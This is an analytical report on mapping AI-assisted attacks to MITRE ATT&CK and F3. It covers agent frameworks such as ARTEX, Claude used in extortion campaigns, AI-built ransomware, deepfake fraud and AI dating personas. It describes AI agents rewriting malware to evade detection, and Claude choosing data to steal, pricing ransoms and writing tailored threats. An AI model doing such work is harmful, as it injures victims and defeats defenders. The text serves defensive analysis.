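Anthropic argues that a new detection rule used to force attackers to spend time on new tools, but that agents might now, "at least in theory", rebuild a tool faster than defenders can write the next rule. Its account of the case has no figures for how often the agents rebuilt a program or how long they took. The case is good evidence that an attacker has automated the whole rebuilding cycle, but not that the agents outpace defenders.

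When an agent keeps rewriting malware to avoid detection, the malware's behavior should last longer than its signatures. A password stealer still has to reach the browser's stored passwords, however often the agent rewrites it. This favors ATT&CK, which catalogues behavior. But many security products also detect behavior, so an agent that keeps trying until nothing raises an alert may eventually change the malware's behavior too.

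Suppose a security product detects a password stealer by the way the stealer injects code into the browser. An AI agent then rewrites the stealer to read the browser's files from outside, so Process Injection (T1055) no longer applies. If MITRE listed the techniques of every version on one page, the page might describe a combination that no single version ever had. If it created a page for each version, it could end up with hundreds of pages for what the attackers consider one tool. MITRE has always had to decide when a changed program becomes a new one, but new versions used to appear less often.

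### Frameworks that anyone can download

GTG-1002 had to build its own scaffolding, but attackers can now get something similar for free. According to Anthropic, the public framework PentAGI reproduces much of that scaffolding. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency reports in *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) that it has seen attackers use PentAGI, ARTEX, Cairn, HexStrike and CyberStrikeAI. Security testers can use the same software legitimately.

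Attackers adopted agents quickly in 2026. In March, Microsoft had seen only early experiments with agents and no large-scale use by attackers, according to VPNCentral's *Microsoft says hackers now use AI across every stage*. In May, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described attackers' use of generative models as "industrial-scale". Its September edition, subtitled "From Prompting to Autonomy", found that espionage groups and criminals were using agents in live operations, which left defenders less time to respond, and were stealing access to paid AI services, according to Mitchell (2026) in *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops*. Jones (2026), in *Threat groups enhance cyberattack capabilities with AI*, reports that the researchers now advise defenders to expect that AI may play some part in any attack.

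ARTEX is the best documented of the frameworks. A developer known as Autumn-27 released it on GitHub in July 2026, according to the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026). An operator describes a goal in ordinary language. Planner agents break it into steps, and worker agents choose tools, run commands and report back. ARTEX has no model of its own, so the operator connects an ordinary commercial or open model, such as Claude, GPT or DeepSeek, though the FBI and CISA call the agents "super intelligence" agents. DeepSeek's low-cost Flash models were the most common on the attackers' installations that researchers have examined.

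Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) names six groups that have used the framework, including Salt Typhoon, which has links to China, and Onyx Sleet, which has links to North Korea. A third, the financially motivated Storm-3358, began using it against financial organizations in October, according to Microsoft's *ARTEX abuse expands as cybercriminals target financial sector* (2026).

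The FBI warns that ARTEX lets people with minimal expertise run complex attacks, which is plausible because the framework does much of the technical work. But Microsoft says the six groups it describes use ARTEX to speed up work they already did, such as scanning networks and attacking passwords. The evidence that ARTEX saves skilled attackers time is stronger than the evidence that it has made beginners capable. A beginner who used it would probably be harder to recognize as a beginner, for the same reasons that the Mexican operator's skill was hard to judge.

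### How many attacks and how many tools

*Who's Hacking With AI, and What They're Using* (Miessler, 2026) introduced two public trackers in November. One lists 286 attacks since 2023 in which attackers used AI or are credibly suspected of using it. According to published reports, AI ran none of the 27 attacks from 2024, but 78 of the 174 (45%) from 2026 so far.

The tracker grades the evidence for each incident as confirmed, strong or suspected, and records the model and what it did. A list of ATT&CK techniques lacks those last two details. But the grades don't show how much the AI decided, which can be unknown even when its use is confirmed. The rise to 45% also depends on what companies choose to publish and how they describe it. Vendors have become much more interested in autonomous attacks since 2024, so some of the increase may come from reporting, but an increase from zero to 78 is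 probably too large for reporting to explain entirely.

The other tracker covers 154 open-source frameworks for AI-driven hacking. Attackers have used 14 of them in real operations, and seven have ties to confirmed breaches. Most may be harmless experiments or tools that only testers use, though attackers could have used others unnoticed. Miessler acknowledges that both trackers have gaps and errors. Some of the gaps must be large, because CISA has responded to "numerous" incidents involving such frameworks but wouldn't say how many federal agencies they had affected (Greig, 2026, *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies*).

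Counts of ARTEX installations are larger but harder to interpret. The FBI cites researchers who found more than 1,600 control consoles exposed to the internet in early November. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) gives 8,427, but that figure includes every console seen between June 1 and November 24, so the difference between the two counts doesn't measure growth. Some of the consoles belong to researchers and professional testers. About 90% of the 8,427 first appeared after the developer took the code off GitHub on October 8. Other people had already copied it, and a commercial version, ARTEX PRO, is available.

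### The FBI's list for ARTEX

The FBI's alert maps ARTEX activity to ATT&CK, which gives a good idea of what an ATT&CK software entry for an attack framework would look like. The mapping lists more than 30 techniques and sub-techniques, from first reconnaissance to lateral movement, and all of them would be familiar to an analyst who had never heard of ARTEX. They include Active Scanning (T1595), Exploit Public-Facing Application (T1190), Web Shell (T1505.003) and Cloud Account (T1087.004).

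This fits CISA's view that agent frameworks change the speed and scale of attacks, but not attackers' techniques or the weaknesses they exploit. As with Anthropic's banned accounts, the mapping weakly supports that view, because it could only contain techniques that ATT&CK already lists. According to CISA's alert, the frameworks also let attackers pursue a greater variety of attack paths. This suggests that the frameworks affect which techniques attackers use in a given attack.

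LAMEHUG's 25 techniques belong to one program with a narrow job, while the FBI's ARTEX list pools the actions of various attackers in different networks, including cloud services and Windows domains. Probably no single intrusion included all of these actions. For a defender, the list shows what ARTEX might do, and it will grow as attackers use ARTEX on new kinds of networks.

It also includes failures. In one case, the agents tried to reach domain controllers, the servers that manage accounts in a Windows network. They tried several methods, including Pass the Hash (T1550.002) and Pass the Ticket (T1550.003), which use stolen credentials in place of a password. Security software blocked the attempts. The IDs are still correct, because the agents did use the techniques. But an agent that tries every available method will collect more IDs than a person who succeeds with the first, which is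 another reason not to read a long list as a sign of skill.

The alert has small problems that are common to many mappings. The FBI presents the headings as ATT&CK phases, but some, such as "Establish Foothold", aren't ATT&CK tactics. One ID has an extra digit, so a program that searched for T1558.003, a way of stealing Windows service credentials, would miss it.

The FBI's alert describes a compromise of a cloud backup service that "enabled access" to more than 2,250 of its customers' systems. A copy of the alert in JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026) has "attempted sign-ins" instead, so it is uncertain whether the attackers got into those systems. Attempted and successful access would get similar taxonomy IDs, although successful access is far more serious for the customers.

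### One intrusion with CyberStrikeAI

A single intrusion can show how a framework chooses between techniques, which a pooled list can't. Microsoft has described one intrusion in detail. On December 1, Maniath and Jasmin (2026) reported in *Threat actors use AI-assisted framework to target Linux systems* on attackers who used CyberStrikeAI. Decipher's *The Age of AI Framework Intrusions is Here* (2026) describes in detail an attack on an internet service provider.

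The table below maps the main steps for illustration. The times start at the first command Microsoft recovered, so they leave out any earlier preparation.

| Time | Action | Technique |
|---|---|---|
| Within 7 minutes | Examines a Linux server | T1082 System Information Discovery |
| Within 7 minutes | Finds credentials for a database | T1552 Unsecured Credentials |
| Within 7 minutes | Starts to query subscriber records | T1213.006 Databases |
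| By 13 minutes | Uploads web shells to three other servers | T1505.003 Web Shell |
| After direct connections to the outside fail | Turns one of the servers into a relay | T1090.001 Internal Proxy |
| After a probe of a database service fails | Changes the request, waits longer and tries again | No separate ID |

The framework was still collecting data while it spread to other servers and set up the relay. Defenders contained the intrusion after a few hours.

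A fixed list of techniques describes such software poorly, because the techniques it uses depend partly on the victim's defenses. The relay appears in the mapping, as Internal Proxy, only because the provider's network blocked direct connections. Without that block, the same framework, given the same goal, might never have used a relay.

The failed probe is a smaller example. The framework adjusted the format of its request and raised the time limit from six seconds to eight. Both attempts would get the same ID, Network Service Discovery (T1046), so the mapping doesn't show the adjustment. An ordinary script can also retry with a longer time limit, so the retry alone wouldn't prove that a model was choosing the steps. The relay is better evidence, because someone or something had to work out why the connections were failing and find a way around it. Decipher allows that a person may have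 guided the operation overall, while the framework handled the individual steps at machine speed.

### Recording a framework as software

MITRE could give ARTEX or CyberStrikeAI a software entry in ATT&CK, as it does for other attack tools that professional testers also use. One of these is Cobalt Strike, a commercial program for testing defenses that criminals have used for years. Its entry lists many techniques, and no operator uses all of them in one attack, so there is already a precedent for listing what a tool might do.

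Analysts can list Cobalt Strike's techniques by taking it apart and finding the functions that its programmers built in. If they took ARTEX apart, they would find the planner, the workers, the console and the connections to tools and models, but not most of the commands, because a model writes those during the attack. They would have to compile ARTEX's list from incidents, and a technique's absence from it would mean only that nobody had reported it yet.

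An entry for ARTEX would still be useful because it would give analysts one name for the framework and its many copies. MITRE could also link the entry to the groups that use the framework, so an analyst who found ARTEX in a network could look up those groups and the techniques seen so far. At present, someone who compares incidents by technique alone cannot tell whether they involved the same framework.

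But the entry would leave out the model, which may matter as much as the framework. ATT&CK would list ARTEX as the same software whether it used a cheap model or a leading one, although the leading model may be able to break into systems that the cheap one can't. The entry could also become outdated if an operator connected a newer model, even if the framework's code stayed the same.

MITRE would also have to decide whether to attribute these actions to the group or to the software, because its rule separates what a group did directly from what its software did unattended. Suppose a spy agency uses ARTEX to find diplomatic mail, and a criminal gang uses it to find customer data. If MITRE applied the rule strictly, nearly every technique would move to the ARTEX page, and the two group pages would have little left except a link to it, so the groups would look almost identical when compared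 by technique. If MITRE instead attributed everything to the groups, as it did with GTG-1002's use of Claude Code, the group pages would list the techniques but would credit people with choices that agents made.

A reasonable compromise would be to list on the software page only what the framework's own code does every time, such as managing web shells or connecting to a model. Campaign entries could list the techniques used in each attack, with a note on which model the attackers used and what they asked it to do. The notes would be free text, so a program that compares IDs would still ignore them.

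The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (December 5, 2026) lists three common signs of an agent: fast decisions, rapid changes to failed requests and the use of newly discovered credentials. These signs may hold across frameworks and models, which would make them more stable than any list of techniques. But only the use of credentials would fit among ATT&CK's techniques, which describe what an attacker does, because the other two signs describe how an attacker works.

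The FBI also lists more specific traces of ARTEX, such as the word "artex" in the name the software sends to websites it contacts. Attackers can easily change that name, and the FBI warns that some may insert the target's domain name or add reassuring words like "authorized".

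## Ransomware and data extortion

Extortion has a stage that most of the attacks described so far lack, in which the attacker frightens the victim into paying. Early ransomware gangs encrypted files and charged for the key. Many gangs now also steal the files and threaten to publish them, and some don't bother with encryption. The security firm Tech Jacks Solutions (2026) gives ATT&CK IDs for the usual sequence. Attackers get in through stolen accounts (T1078) or flawed public-facing software (T1190), send data out over their control channel (T1041), encrypt the originals (T1486) and demand money (T1657, Financial Theft).

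### Ransomware for sale

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes GTG-5004, a seller in Britain who used Claude to develop ransomware and had advertised it on criminal forums since at least that January. The basic program cost $400, a kit with a console for managing victims cost $800, and a tool for hiding Windows programs from antivirus software cost $1,200. Anthropic believes the seller couldn't have programmed the encryption or fixed faults without Claude.

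This is better evidence of low skill than investigators had for the Mexican operator, but an expert who delegates everything can leave much the same evidence. The same report describes a Russian-speaking malware developer who knew Windows internals well but still relied on Claude for most of the programming.

The seller's use of Claude would be hard to see in a customer's attack, because none of the techniques assigned to the customer would indicate it. A customer who bought and used the $400 program would be assigned Obtain Capabilities: Malware (T1588.001), Data Encrypted for Impact (T1486) and, because the program deletes Windows' own backup copies, Inhibit System Recovery (T1490).

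The customer may not have gained much from AI, since criminals who can't program have been able to rent ransomware for years. *Ransomware 3.0* (Raz, Udeshi and colleagues, 2025) attributes 44% of the world's ransomware incidents in 2022 to LockBit, a group that rented out its ransomware. Most of the benefit probably went to the seller, who could now compete with real programmers. Anthropic describes the seller's advertisements but no attack that used the product.

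### One operator and 17 organizations

Anthropic's August 2025 report also covers GTG-2002, a criminal who used Claude Code in an extortion campaign that may have affected 17 or more organizations in a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. The operator threatened to publish stolen data but did not encrypt anything.

GTG-2002's operator gave Claude a file of preferred methods, but according to Anthropic, Claude still decided how to get into networks, which data to take and how to word the demands. GTG-1002's operators, whom Anthropic caught a few weeks later, decided themselves which data to take. GTG-2002 therefore seems to have left more of the important decisions to Claude, though Anthropic doesn't estimate Claude's share of the work or how often the operator stepped in.

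The table below is an illustrative mapping of the campaign. Artificial Intelligence (T1588.007) would apply to the case as a whole.

| Step | Closest entry | What the entry leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Claude scans thousands of VPN gateways for weak ones | T1595.002 Vulnerability Scanning | How many it scanned |
| Claude extracts credentials inside a network | T1003 OS Credential Dumping | Who chose the machines |
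| Claude disguises attack tools as Microsoft programs | T1036.005 Match Legitimate Resource Name or Location | That Claude suggested new disguises after earlier attempts failed |
| Claude guides the move to other machines | Lateral Movement tactic | The method, which Anthropic doesn't specify |
| Claude selects and copies sensitive records | T1005 Data from Local System; Exfiltration tactic | Why it chose those records |
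| Claude works out how much to demand from the victim's accounts | No close match | The whole step |
| Claude writes a ransom note for that victim | T1683 Generate Content | What makes the threat specific to the victim |
| The note appears when the computer starts | T1491.001 Internal Defacement | Very little |
| The victim receives a demand for Bitcoin | T1657 Financial Theft | The amount and the deadline |

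The break-in and the theft map to ATT&CK about as well as they would for a human intruder. Some steps in the table have only a tactic because Anthropic's account lacks the detail needed to choose a technique. ATT&CK has plenty of techniques for moving through a network and sending data out. If the operator had also encrypted the files, T1486 (Data Encrypted for Impact) would have covered that step exactly.

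### Prices and threats

Existing taxonomies describe the attack less well once Claude has the data. Claude read each victim's financial records to set a ransom, usually between $75,000 and $500,000. It wrote ransom notes that quoted the victim's financial figures and number of employees and included threats based on the regulations in the victim's industry. It also wrote "profit plans" that compared ways of making money from the data, including blackmailing the organization, selling the data to other criminals and extorting the people whose records it had taken.

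One gang might demand $200,000 from every victim, while another reads each victim's accounts first and demands $150,000 from a clinic and $20,000 from a small charity. Both gangs' behavior is classified under the same ATT&CK technique, T1657 (Financial Theft). But the charity's negotiator needs to know which gang it is dealing with, because claiming that the charity can't pay won't work on a gang that has seen its bank balance.

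ATT&CK has some reason to leave out pricing, which happens on the attacker's side, where the victim's security tools can't detect or block it. However, ATT&CK does include other activity that victims can't see, such as Gather Victim Org Information (T1591). That is the closest technique to pricing, but it covers research for choosing and planning an attack, before the attacker has stolen anything.

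Real entries also lose details of extortion. MITRE ATT&CK lists the ShinyHunters group's phone calls, texts and emails demanding Bitcoin under Financial Theft, and the 72-hour deadline appears only in the free text. MITRE's *ShinyHunters (G1057)* lists the websites where the group publishes stolen data under Domains (T1583.001), together with web addresses that imitate Microsoft's. The group uses the publishing sites to pressure victims and the imitations to deceive them, but both have the same ID, so a program that compares only IDs can't distinguish them.

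### Many victims at once

In its September 2026 report on misuse, Anthropic describes several suspected ShinyHunters affiliates under the name GTG-50014. One broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The affiliate then copied a store of login sessions with more than 2,100 sets of access tokens, which let software log in without a password. The tokens were for the Microsoft cloud accounts of more than 40 companies. This took about 34 hours, and AI agents did nearly all of the work.

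These figures are a poor measure of what AI added. The rate of about one token set per minute doesn't show how fast the agents worked, because copying one database can capture thousands of tokens. The number of companies depends partly on how many customers the provider had. Anthropic also doesn't report that the attackers used the tokens to get into all 40 companies.

A long list of victims is weak evidence that an attacker used AI, because ShinyHunters attacked many companies without agents doing nearly all the work. In 2025 the group took more than a billion records from Salesforce customers by tricking employees over the phone, according to Krebs on Security (2025), and then used a website to threaten dozens of Fortune 500 firms. The Record reports that the campaign affected hundreds of businesses.

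The operators in these cases often didn't understand the systems they were attacking, which is Anthropic's better evidence of uplift. They gave the AI a general goal, such as finding customer data, and left it to work out each network. An attacker who doesn't have to learn every new network can attack more of them.

ATT&CK would not record this growth. It has a campaign entry for the Salesforce thefts, but campaign entries list each technique once, whether the attackers used it on one company or on hundreds. A mapping of GTG-2002 would likewise list T1657 once for all its ransom demands. Someone who wanted to know whether AI lets each operator attack more organizations would have to count the victims in the original reports.

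### The hours before the theft

Speed matters even more in data extortion than in ordinary ransomware, because a company can restore encrypted files from a backup but can't take back stolen ones. Its best chance is to stop the attacker between the break-in and the theft.

In one GTG-50014 case, the attacker went from a single stolen developer token to full control of the victim's cloud environment in about three hours. In another, the attacker stole data in bulk within hours of first access. The FBI reports that attackers gained privileged access in under three hours in some ARTEX intrusions.

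Suppose an attacker with a stolen token needs three hours to reach a company's customer database, and an alert goes off after 20 minutes. An analyst who sees the alert at once has two hours and 40 minutes to cancel the token, but one who sees it the next morning is too late. If the attacker had needed three days, either analyst could have stopped the theft.

This is why the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) recommends that companies cancel compromised credentials and isolate affected machines automatically, and have staff review the incident afterward. Automatic measures will sometimes lock out a legitimate administrator, but that may be a reasonable price when the alternative is to wait for someone to read the alert. (The FBI uses "super intelligence" for AI because an executive order directs it to, according to Skinner (2026), in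 *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*.)

ATT&CK leaves out speed because a technique describes behavior common to many attackers, and speed is a property of a particular attack. An intruder can use a stolen account for a minute or a year, and ATT&CK classifies both under the technique Valid Accounts. MITRE records when each campaign was first and last seen, but only to the month.

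The FBI's ARTEX alert from November 2026 comes close to being a government mapping of AI-assisted extortion to ATT&CK. It covers financially motivated attacks on South Korean financial institutions, in which the attackers took personal information about roughly 67,000 people. The alert warns of a "compressed detection window" in a list of risks, outside its ATT&CK table. The table's column for observed activity mentions permission checks that took less than a second and a survey of more than 110,000 entries in a Windows directory, but the IDs next to these descriptions, such as Cloud Infrastructure Discovery (T1580), don't record speed or size.

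### PromptLock

It can be hard to establish whether an extortion attack used AI, or even whether there was an attack. On August 27, 2025, the security company ESET (2025) announced that it had discovered the first AI-powered ransomware, PromptLock. The program contained written instructions telling an open model from OpenAI to produce scripts that searched, copied or encrypted the victim's files.

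Two days later, ESET learned that PromptLock was a research prototype from New York University, according to NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work*. iTnews' *Academic researchers created AI-powered "PromptLock" ransomware* reports that the researchers had uploaded it to VirusTotal, a service that scans suspicious files, without clearly marking it as academic work. ESET had already called the program a proof of concept in its announcement, so its main mistake was about who had made it.

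The prototype also covered only part of a ransomware attack. Raz and colleagues, who built it, had the model survey a computer, identify sensitive files, attack them and write a ransom note. They assumed the program was already on the victim's computer and left out spreading to other machines, negotiation and payment. NYU Tandon therefore went beyond what the experiment showed when it described models that can "autonomously execute complete cyberattacks."

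An analyst could have correctly mapped PromptLock to techniques such as File and Directory Discovery (T1083) and Data Encrypted for Impact (T1486). The instructions inside the program proved that it used an AI model. But neither the code nor the mapping could show whether a criminal had written the program or whether it had any victims.

### The 80% claim

By contrast, *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from MIT Sloan and the company Safe Security, covered many real attacks but gave little evidence that they involved AI. It attributed 2,272 of 2,811 ransomware incidents, or 80.83%, to attackers who used AI.

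The 2,272 incidents are all the attacks recorded for eight groups. Once the researchers had labeled a group as an AI user, they counted every one of its attacks, whether or not there was evidence that it involved a model. One wrong label could therefore change the result substantially. LockBit accounts for 815 of the attacks, and without them the share falls to 52%.

The evidence for the labels was also poor. The paper cites CISA advisories for LockBit and three other groups, but Kevin Beaumont, who also criticized Anthropic's report on GTG-1002, objected that the advisories never mention AI. For Akira's 314 attacks, which took place in 2024, the paper cites a web page whose title predicts AI-driven attacks in 2025. Siegel and colleagues also describe the 2017 WannaCry and NotPetya outbreaks as "AI-powered" attacks. They seem to have treated automation as a sign of AI.

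Others repeated the figure as fact before critics challenged the paper. In *When Ransomware Meets AI*, Sivesind (2025) wrote that the figure was based on "comprehensive, real-world data". MIT Sloan withdrew the paper after criticism from Beaumont and another security researcher, Marcus Hutchins, according to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward*. Techzine reports that MIT Sloan also gave the accompanying blog post a more neutral title.

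Beaumont went too far in the other direction. In a post quoted in Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study*, he wrote that "Generative AI ransomware is not a thing", because companies that investigate break-ins still trace most attacks to stolen credentials and unpatched devices. Those findings are good evidence that attackers get in by familiar routes, but they don't rule out AI, since a victim's logs may look the same whether a person or a model wrote the exploit. SecurityWeek's *PromptLock Only PoC, but AI-Powered Ransomware Is Real* points out that criminals were already using AI in encryption and extortion attacks.

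### What the label needs

An investigator who calls an attack "AI-enabled" should have evidence from that attack, such as conversations with a model, instructions to a model inside the malware, or the attacker's own files. A group's reputation, the speed of the attack, or a long list of victims isn't enough. The investigator should also say what the AI did, because polishing a ransom note is very different from choosing which records to steal.

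ATT&CK's ID for obtaining AI, T1588.007, doesn't show how strong the evidence is. If an analyst had added it to LockBit's techniques because of the MIT paper, it would look the same as it does in the entry for GTG-1002, even though Anthropic had those attackers' conversations with Claude. Readers could tell the difference in evidence only from the citation beside the ID.

GTG-2002 meets this standard because Anthropic could see Claude working inside victims' networks. The evidence for GTG-50014 is also good, but the case shows that a provider's records can be misleading. The affiliates stole AI keys from their victims and used one for about three weeks to attack other organizations, so those attacks would at first have appeared to come from the key's owner.

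An attack by one of GTG-5004's customers would be harder to label. Claude helped build the ransomware, but the customer might never have used a model. In that case, "AI-built ransomware" would be accurate, but "AI-enabled attack" would wrongly suggest that AI had helped carry out the attack.

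## Fraud and impersonation

Extortionists usually break into a network before they demand money, so ATT&CK covers most of what they do. Fraudsters may not break into anything. *Banks Unite to Fight Financial Fraud with a Common Language* (Trifiletti) describes a scam in which callers faked Chase Bank's phone number and warned customers that someone had broken into their accounts. After gaining the customers' trust, the callers persuaded them to transfer money through Zelle, a US payment service. Because the customers made the payments themselves, Chase's security staff would have had no intruder to find.

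A few ATT&CK entries apply to such a scam. Tricking the customer comes under Social Engineering (T1684), which MITRE added in version 19, and taking the money comes under Financial Theft (T1657), which also covers ransom demands. But ATT&CK has little on what happens in between. *Fraud Fighters Unite with MITRE F3* (Cunningham, Sundar and Bergeron, 2026) says that ATT&CK leaves out how fraudsters prepare accounts, manipulate transactions and extract value. *FIST* (2025), which proposes another framework for fraud, says that ATT&CK doesn't fully capture how fraudsters manipulate people over several stages.

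### MITRE's catalogue for fraud

MITRE announced its fraud framework, F3, in May 2025. According to *Fight Fraud with Threat-Informed Defense* (Sundar, 2025), banks struggled to connect what their security teams detected with what happened to customers because there was no detailed list of fraud techniques comparable to ATT&CK. The first version of F3 came out in April 2026. MITRE developed it with help from banks, industry associations and security companies, and drew on four existing fraud frameworks, including one from the payment company Stripe. For now, F3 concentrates on fraud as banks experience it.

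F3 has seven tactics. Five share their names with ATT&CK tactics: Reconnaissance, Resource Development, Initial Access, Execution and Defense Evasion (which ATT&CK no longer uses). Some have a wider meaning in F3. Execution, for example, covers starting a fraudulent payment as well as running malicious code.

The other two tactics, Positioning and Monetization, are new. *MITRE Fight Fraud Framework (MITRE F3)* (Bergeron, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) defines Positioning as what a fraudster does, after gaining access, to collect or manipulate data or otherwise prepare for the fraud. Monetization is turning assets, often stolen ones, into money or value that the fraudster can use. It includes selling stolen digital assets, moving funds out of compromised accounts and converting the proceeds into forms that are hard to trace.

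Suppose a thief logs in to a customer's bank account with a stolen password, links it to an outside account, transfers $9,000 there and converts the money to cryptocurrency. In F3, these four steps come under Initial Access, Positioning, Execution and Monetization. In ATT&CK, the login is Valid Accounts (T1078), and the transfer and conversion would both come under Financial Theft. Linking the accounts has no obvious place in ATT&CK, but it may be the most useful step for the bank to catch, because it happens before any money leaves.

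Blaze Infosec's *MITRE Fight Fraud Framework* gives account linking and loan requests on a compromised account as examples of Positioning. ATT&CK has one technique for turning access into money, Financial Theft, which the company overlooks when it claims that ATT&CK doesn't model this step at all. That technique covers everything from ransoms to fake invoices, so it is too broad to help a bank's fraud team much.

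F3 reuses ATT&CK's IDs for techniques that are already in ATT&CK, and the techniques F3 adds have IDs that begin with F1. A bank can therefore describe a break-in and the fraud that followed it in a single list.

The design document mentions AI only in a foreword by the cyber risk executive Matt Berninger, who includes "the ease of impersonation via generative AI" among the conditions that help fraud thrive. None of the seven tactic descriptions refers to AI, which is consistent with F3's design rules. One rule is that a technique must describe what the fraudster does, and a tool doesn't count as a technique. By that rule, a caller who imitates a bank customer with a cloned voice uses the same technique as a caller who is a good mimic. Another rule is that the bank must be able to see a technique's effects during the fraud. A bank can usually see a payment, but it may know nothing about the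 conversation that led to it.

### The deepfake video call at Arup

In 2024, a finance employee at the engineering firm Arup authorized 15 transfers worth HK$200 million (about $26 million) after joining a video conference with what appeared to be the chief financial officer and several colleagues. According to Adaptive Security's *AI Deepfake Impersonation Attacks*, everyone else on the call was synthetic.

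*Deepfake Social Engineering*, a white paper from 2021, reported that criminals had already run phone scams using fake audio of people their victims knew. It also predicted that synthetic media would let one person or a small group launch far more attacks. Adaptive Security, which sells training against such attacks, nevertheless presents the case as the moment when deepfake impersonation stopped being only a research topic.

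The table maps the Arup fraud in both catalogues for illustration.

| Step | ATT&CK | F3 |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers create a fake executive and fake colleagues | T1683.002 Audio-Visual Content | Create Fake Materials, loosely |
| They pose as these people on a video call | T1684.001 Impersonation | Impersonation |
| The employee authorizes 15 transfers | No separate entry | Execution tactic |
| The attackers receive the money | T1657 Financial Theft | Monetization tactic |

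ATT&CK describes fake voices and faces better than F3 does. Audio-Visual Content, a form of Generate Content, covers synthetic voice recordings and video that attackers alter live during a call. F3's Create Fake Materials has sub-techniques only for documents and websites. But the ATT&CK ID doesn't establish that attackers used a deepfake, or any AI. MITRE ATT&CK's *Generate Content* (2026) lists five groups as examples of Audio-Visual Content, and only one description mentions AI. Another of the five, the ransomware group The Gentlemen, puts a branded picture on its victims' desktops.

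ATLAS has a more specific entry, Deepfake-Assisted Phishing (AML.T0052.001). It covers cloned voices in phone calls and fake video in live conferences, according to MITRE D3FEND's *Deepfake-Assisted Phishing*. An analyst counting deepfake frauds would therefore do better to search for that ID.

ATT&CK also fits the impersonation better than F3 does, which is surprising for a fraud. Its Impersonation sub-technique explicitly covers posing as an executive to get a payment. F3's Impersonation has two sub-techniques, according to Arsen's *What is Impersonation?*. In one, the fraudster poses as a customer to deceive bank staff, and in the other, as a bank employee or official to deceive a customer. A fake executive who deceives the company's own staff fits neither, so an analyst would have to use the parent technique. F3 probably has this gap because it started with the frauds that banks deal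 with directly.

Both catalogues classify impersonation as a way of avoiding detection. ATT&CK lists Social Engineering under Stealth, and F3 lists Impersonation under Defense Evasion. That makes some sense, because an employee who willingly makes a payment sets off few alarms. But the attackers' immediate goal on the call was to get the employee's approval, and a chart of the tactics would show only that they had hidden something.

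F3 describes the movement of money better than ATT&CK because it separates making the payment from cashing out, while ATT&CK has one technique for both. But Bergeron and colleagues describe Execution as the fraudster's own actions, whereas at Arup an employee with the authority to pay made the transfers. Neither mapping shows that there were 15 transfers or how much they were worth.

The ATT&CK entries would have been only partly useful to Arup's security staff. MITRE's detection advice for Impersonation covers only email, with signs such as a display name that doesn't match the sender's address, so it wouldn't have helped with a video call. MITRE ATT&CK's *Social Engineering* (2026) has more relevant advice, such as looking for payment approvals that depart from the normal pattern soon after a suspicious message or request. MITRE also recommends confirming requests through a separate channel,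 such as a phone call. Now that voices are easy to clone, a call works only if the employee places it, using a number the company already has.

### Dating apps with 4,700 fake people

The Arup attackers exploited an employee's existing trust in colleagues. Romance scammers have to build trust with a stranger, often over weeks of conversation, which used to limit how many victims each scammer could manage.

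Anthropic's September 2026 report describes a Chinese app studio, GTG-15001, that used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps and to play most of the people on them. The studio advertised the service as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic found more than 4,700 AI personas talking with at least 25,000 people.

About a quarter of the profiles belonged to real people, whom the studio paid for each message, video call and social media follow. They did what Claude couldn't, which made the apps seem genuine. A model from another provider suggested their replies, so even a conversation with a real person was partly automated. Users had a limited number of messages and bought more with in-app coins.

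Claude's personas accounted for about 2.36 million messages in the two weeks. If Claude wrote all of them, it did the work of roughly 170 people, each sending 1,000 messages a day. This is a rough estimate, and a studio with enough money could have hired that many people. Anthropic doesn't report how much the users spent, so the scale of the harm is less clear than the scale of the deception.

An analyst could map the personas to Generate Content and the payments, more loosely, to Financial Theft. Social Engineering fits less well than its name suggests, because MITRE defines it by results such as unauthorized access, disclosure of sensitive information and approval of changes. Buying coins to keep chatting isn't quite any of these.

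F3 has a different problem, because a user's bank sees only a customer making purchases in an app. The purchases can look normal, so the bank might never open a fraud case.

Neither catalogue has a step for building the relationship, although the whole business depended on it. The personas followed a fixed sequence of conversational stages, and the studio's software tracked which users had begun to suspect they were talking to a bot. A scam framework from F-Secure, a Finnish security company, would describe this better. Its seven tactics include "Victim Contact and Engagement" and "Persistence of Scam", and it has an entry called "Improve Bait with AI".

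### North Korean IT workers

In some frauds, the fraudster has to do real work. North Korea has for years placed IT workers in foreign companies under false identities to earn money for the government. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that some of these workers used Claude to invent professional backgrounds, pass coding tests and then do the job. Their employers included Fortune 500 technology companies.

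Anthropic concluded that people who couldn't write basic code or communicate professionally in English could now get and keep these jobs. North Korea used to spend years training its IT workers, so its training capacity limited how many it could place. If Anthropic is right, AI has largely removed that limit. As with the ransomware seller, though, heavy reliance on Claude doesn't prove that a worker lacked the skill. The scheme is also older than language models, so some of the workers could do such jobs without them.

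MITRE ATT&CK covers the preparation fairly well. Its entry for Written Content (T1683.001) includes "fabricated employment credentials and documentation" and the material that keeps a false persona going over time. It covers the later stages less well. An analyst might add Valid Accounts for the worker's login, but the employer issued it willingly. No technique covers doing the job itself, because the worker mostly does what any other employee does, such as fixing bugs and answering messages. If the worker also stole source code, ATT&CK would have techniques for the theft.

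MITRE ATT&CK's examples of the Impersonation sub-technique include two North Korean operations, Contagious Interview and Operation Dream Job, in which the attackers posed as recruiters to get job seekers to install malware. The IT workers instead pose as job seekers. An analyst who compared only IDs might group the two schemes together, but they require different defenses. A company has to warn its staff about unexpected job offers to guard against fake recruiters, and check the identity of the people it hires to guard against fake applicants.

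F3 doesn't fit this case well either. The employer pays the worker's salary through its normal payroll, and its bank has little reason to question the payment.

### Language, scale and skill

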